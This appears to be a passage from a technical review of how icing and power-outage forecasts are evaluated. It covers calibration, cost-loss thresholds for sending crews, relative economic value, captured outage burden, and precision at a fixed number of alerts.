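Isotonic regression maps forecast probabilities to observed frequencies with a curve that can rise or stay level but never fall. It can give two forecasts the same value but cannot reverse their order, so it has little effect on AP unless it creates many ties. The curve was fitted by training a model on 80% of the training data and comparing its forecasts with what happened in the other 20%. It was then applied to forecasts from a model trained on all the training data, at stations that had not been used to train either model or fit the curve.

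They planned to compare the three versions by Brier score, reliability, ROC area and AP, but neither their article nor its supplement gives the scores. Their main results come from the unweighted, uncorrected model. The design of the comparison is still useful, but without the scores it doesn't show whether one version is better.

The 80:20 split was random, so half-hourly forecasts from the same icy night could end up in both parts. The model would then look more accurate on the 20% than it would at a new station, and the curve might correct the model's overconfidence too little. Splitting by station or by storm would avoid this.

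### When sending a crew pays

The probability at which an operator should act follows from the costs. Let *C* be the cost of sending a crew, *L* the loss if ice forms and nobody has acted, and α the share of that loss a crew prevents. With a chance *p* of ice, the expected costs are

send a crew: *C* + *p*(1 − α)*L*

stay home: *pL*

Sending the crew is cheaper when *C* is less than *p*α*L*, which gives the rule

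act when *p* > *C* / (α*L*)

Bodnar and colleagues illustrate this with a cost of $50,000, a loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.6. The crew prevents $240,000 of the loss, so the threshold is 50,000 / 240,000, or 20.8%. If a site needs a helicopter, which adds $75,000 to the cost, the threshold rises to 52%. Their table of inputs calls the $400,000 an "avoidable loss". If that figure already excludes the damage a crew can't prevent, the threshold without a helicopter falls to 12.5%. A utility would need to estimate its own costs and losses.

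The rule also sets a minimum precision of 20.8%, above which a batch of alerts saves more than it costs. Such a batch can still include alerts that lose money. In the 20-case example, if each hour is a separate dispatch, acting on every forecast above 20.8% takes nine trips, which save $480,000 and cost $450,000. Acting only on the top four would catch the same two icing hours and save a net $280,000. The other five trips catch no icing, which could be luck with only 20 cases. If the pattern persisted over several winters, it would mean the probabilities were too high and needed recalibration.

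Applying the same prices to the simulation by Loveday and colleagues shows how much calibration can matter. The table gives the savings relative to never sending a crew, calculated from the distribution they used.

| Forecast | Precision-recall area | Cases with a crew sent | Average saving per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.275 | 20% | $3,470 |
| Halved | 0.275 | 0.5% | $250 |
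| Doubled | 0.275 | 50% | −$620 |
| With random noise | 0.224 | 26% | $870 |

The noisy forecast has the smallest area but saves more than the halved or doubled forecast. The Brier score ranks the halved forecast second, ahead of the noisy one, because it averages users' losses over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, with equal weight. That average includes the losses of users who act at 70%, which are irrelevant to a utility with a threshold of 20.8%.

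A Murphy diagram addresses this by plotting the loss at each threshold. At a threshold θ, a false alarm has a loss of θ and a miss has a loss of 1 − θ, up to a constant factor. At 20.8%, a miss therefore counts 3.8 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio is lower than the eightfold difference in their dollar costs because a correct alert also costs $50,000 and prevents only part of the loss.

Loveday and colleagues used the diagram to compare automated thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia with the official versions that meteorologists had edited. The edited forecasts were at least as good as the automated ones at most thresholds but worse between 22% and 29%. The meteorologists had often capped probabilities just below 30% to match a separate outlook. This helped users who act at 30% or more and harmed those who act at slightly lower probabilities.

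### How the product formula sends out too many crews

Bodnar and colleagues apply the 20.8% threshold to the probability of any ice in 24 hours, which they calculate from hourly probabilities as if the hours were independent. They also give the matching threshold for the mean hourly probability:

−ln(1 − 0.208) / 24 = 0.97%

Under this formula, a crew sets out once the mean hourly chance of ice passes about 1%. With a constant hourly forecast of 3.68%, a crew would therefore go out every day of the year, although only 8.7% of windows have ice. At that rate, always sending a crew costs an average of $63,920 per window, compared with $34,800 for never sending one.

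The clustering of ice gives a rough idea of a better threshold. If an icy window contains about ten hours of rime, as the reported base rates imply, a mean hourly probability of 1% corresponds to about a 2.4% chance of any ice in the window. The crew would then cost $50,000 and prevent an expected loss of less than $6,000. On the same assumption, the mean hourly probability would have to reach about 9% for the chance of any ice to reach 20.8%.

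These figures show that the window probabilities need their own reliability check, even if the hourly ones are calibrated. They don't show how often crews would be sent out unnecessarily with the actual model, because the formula does less harm when forecasts are confident. Requiring two consecutive forecasts above the threshold, as the team proposes, would prevent some brief false alarms but not those caused by a bias that persists from one run to the next.

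### Relative economic value

Relative economic value expresses the savings from a forecast as a share of the savings a perfect forecast would bring:

value = (cost with climatology − cost with the forecast) / (cost with climatology − cost with perfect foresight)

A forecast's relative economic value is the saving it achieves over climatology, divided by the saving a perfect forecast would achieve. It is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for one that saves nothing. Bodnar and colleagues report a value of 57% for the rime forecasts, from average costs of $69,064 with climatology, $51,913 with GFT-HQ and $39,055 with perfect foresight.

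These costs do not follow from the stated inputs. With perfect foresight, a crew goes out only when ice will form, and each such window costs $50,000 plus the $160,000 of damage the crew cannot prevent. At a base rate of 8.7%, that averages 0.087 × $210,000, or about $18,300 per window, less than half the published figure. All three published costs are also higher than the $34,800 average cost of never sending a crew.

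The published cost of perfect foresight is consistent with a base rate of 18.6%. If that were the true share of icy windows, the rime forecast's lift over random would be 3.9 instead of 8.3. Alternatively, the team may have calculated the costs with other prices or for a different set of cases, such as the winter months. The 57% would still hold if all three costs were too high by the same factor, but readers can't confirm that. The default settings also assume that crews need no time to mobilize, which favors the forecast.

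Precision and recall are enough to calculate a simpler version of this value. If the threshold *c* = *C* / (α*L*) is above the base rate, the cheapest policy without a forecast is never to act. Relative to that policy,

value = recall × (1 − *c* / precision) / (1 − *c*)

The forecast in the earlier example has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, which give a precision of 0.60 at the window base rate. Its alerts have a value of 66% for a user with a threshold of 20.8%, but only 23% for a user with a threshold of 52%. The same precision-recall curve can therefore have very different value for two utilities.

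Golkar and colleagues calculated this kind of value for outage forecasts over a range of cost-loss ratios. It peaked at a ratio of 0.022, close to the base rate, where always acting and never acting cost the same and a forecast can add the most value. The peak fell from 0.377 for forecasts one day ahead to 0.302 for forecasts five days ahead. These are potential values, because the calculation picks the best alert threshold for each ratio after the fact. Halving every probability would not change them, so, like AP, they do not reflect poor calibration. To measure what it would actually have saved, a utility would need to fix its threshold before the test period.

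### A better score without better crew placement

When crews are scarce, the main decision is where to send them. Golkar and colleagues tested how well a model guides this decision using captured outage burden, the severity-weighted share of outages that occur in the 10% of counties the model ranked highest, where crews would wait. This measures how well crews are placed but not how many people they help. Severity is relative to a county's size, so a small county with half its customers out counts as much as a large county with half its customers out.

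Adding data on soil, snow and tree cover to the weather forecasts raised the area under the precision-recall curve one day ahead from 0.103 to 0.121, a gain of 17.5%. The captured burden in the 72 worst windows rose by 2.8 percentage points one day ahead (95% interval −0.3 to 6.9) and fell by 2.4 points five days ahead. Neither change was statistically significant, but the one-day interval includes useful improvements, so the result doesn't rule out that the extra data help.

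The team gives two reasons for the gap. The precision-recall area covers the whole ranking, while crew placement depends only on which counties make the top 10%. The area is also calculated from 4.7 million cases and the captured burden from only 72 windows, so a real gain in captured burden is harder to detect. A third reason follows from how the measures work. The area pools all windows, so a model can increase it by scoring dangerous weeks higher than safer ones, which doesn't help choose between counties on the same day.

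The national average also hides local changes. The extra data improved crew placement in 748 counties and worsened it in 1,056.

With the full set of inputs, captured burden was a third lower for forecasts made five days ahead than for those made one day ahead. Placing crews by each county's past outage rate gave a captured burden of about 0.19, and perfect foresight would have given 0.893. The last column of the table includes only counties within 24 hours of the start of an outage, where a forecast can still make a difference.

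| Lead time | All outages | New outages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.356 | 0.506 |
| 2 days | 0.327 | 0.465 |
| 3 days | 0.316 | 0.431 |
| 5 days | 0.238 | 0.347 |

The columns have different totals, so only their trends can be compared. For new outages, waiting for the one-day forecast instead of acting on the three-day forecast gains 7.5 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 12.1. For all outages, the gain could be zero.

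Waiting can also mean fewer crews, because other utilities compete for them. For all outages, a utility that placed every requested crew three days ahead captured 0.316 of the burden, while one that waited until the last day and got only 60% of its crews captured 0.258. The two choices break even if about 83% of crews are still available on the last day, although the interval runs from 63% to 100%. A precision-recall curve can't show which choice is better, because that depends on how many crews other utilities leave available.

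### Precision at a fixed number of alerts

If a utility can respond to a fixed number of alerts, precision at that number is a more direct measure than AP. *Beyond Churn* (Chopra, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ranks bank clients by the risk that they will move money to another institution, and reports precision at several cutoffs. About 5% of test cases were events, and the precision-recall area was 0.823. Precision was 95.3% among the top 1% of cases, 94.9% among the top 2% and 82.0% among the top 5%. A team deciding how many clients to call can use these three figures directly, but the area of 0.823 would match the team's precision only by coincidence.

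Chopra and colleagues did not test calibration and say the scores are mainly useful for ranking. But they also multiply each probability by the amount of money at risk to decide whom to contact first. Halving every probability would not change that order, but distorting high and low probabilities by different factors could. The same applies to power lines with different potential losses. With an α of 0.6, a crew prevents an expected loss of $180,000 on a line with a 30% chance of ice and $1 million at stake, but only $72,000 on a line with a 60% chance and $200,000 at stake. A crew that ranked the lines by probability alone would choose the second line.

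The alert limit has to apply to each decision, not to the whole test set. Suppose a utility can send out three crews a day. The top 1% of a winter's forecasts may come almost entirely from two stormy weeks, when the utility could respond to only a few of them. Scoring the top three sites each day matches the utility's actual choice. But when only one site has ice, precision that day cannot exceed one third, so the evaluator should also report the score of a perfect ranking. A fixed number of alerts would also send out three crews on a clear day in July. Sending up to three crews, and only to sites with a forecast probability above 20.8%, avoids this but again requires calibrated probabilities.

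When a forecaster must catch most events, the number of false alarms at a fixed recall is more useful. Yi and Seo added weather maps of the surrounding area to their road-ice model, and the ROC area rose by about 0.03. With the threshold set to detect 80% of onsets within three hours, false alarms fell 62%, from 3.96 to 1.50 per station per day, but the median warning time also fell, from 151 to 128 minutes. They chose each threshold using the same observations they scored, so a road crew setting its threshold before winter would probably do somewhat worse.

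AP is still useful while a model is under development and nobody knows how many crews will be available. It depends on the rank of every event, whereas precision at three alerts a day is unaffected by the order of sites below third place and can change sharply when a single site moves into or out of the top three. Once the utility has settled its crew numbers and costs, it can use them to rescore the candidate models before choosing one.
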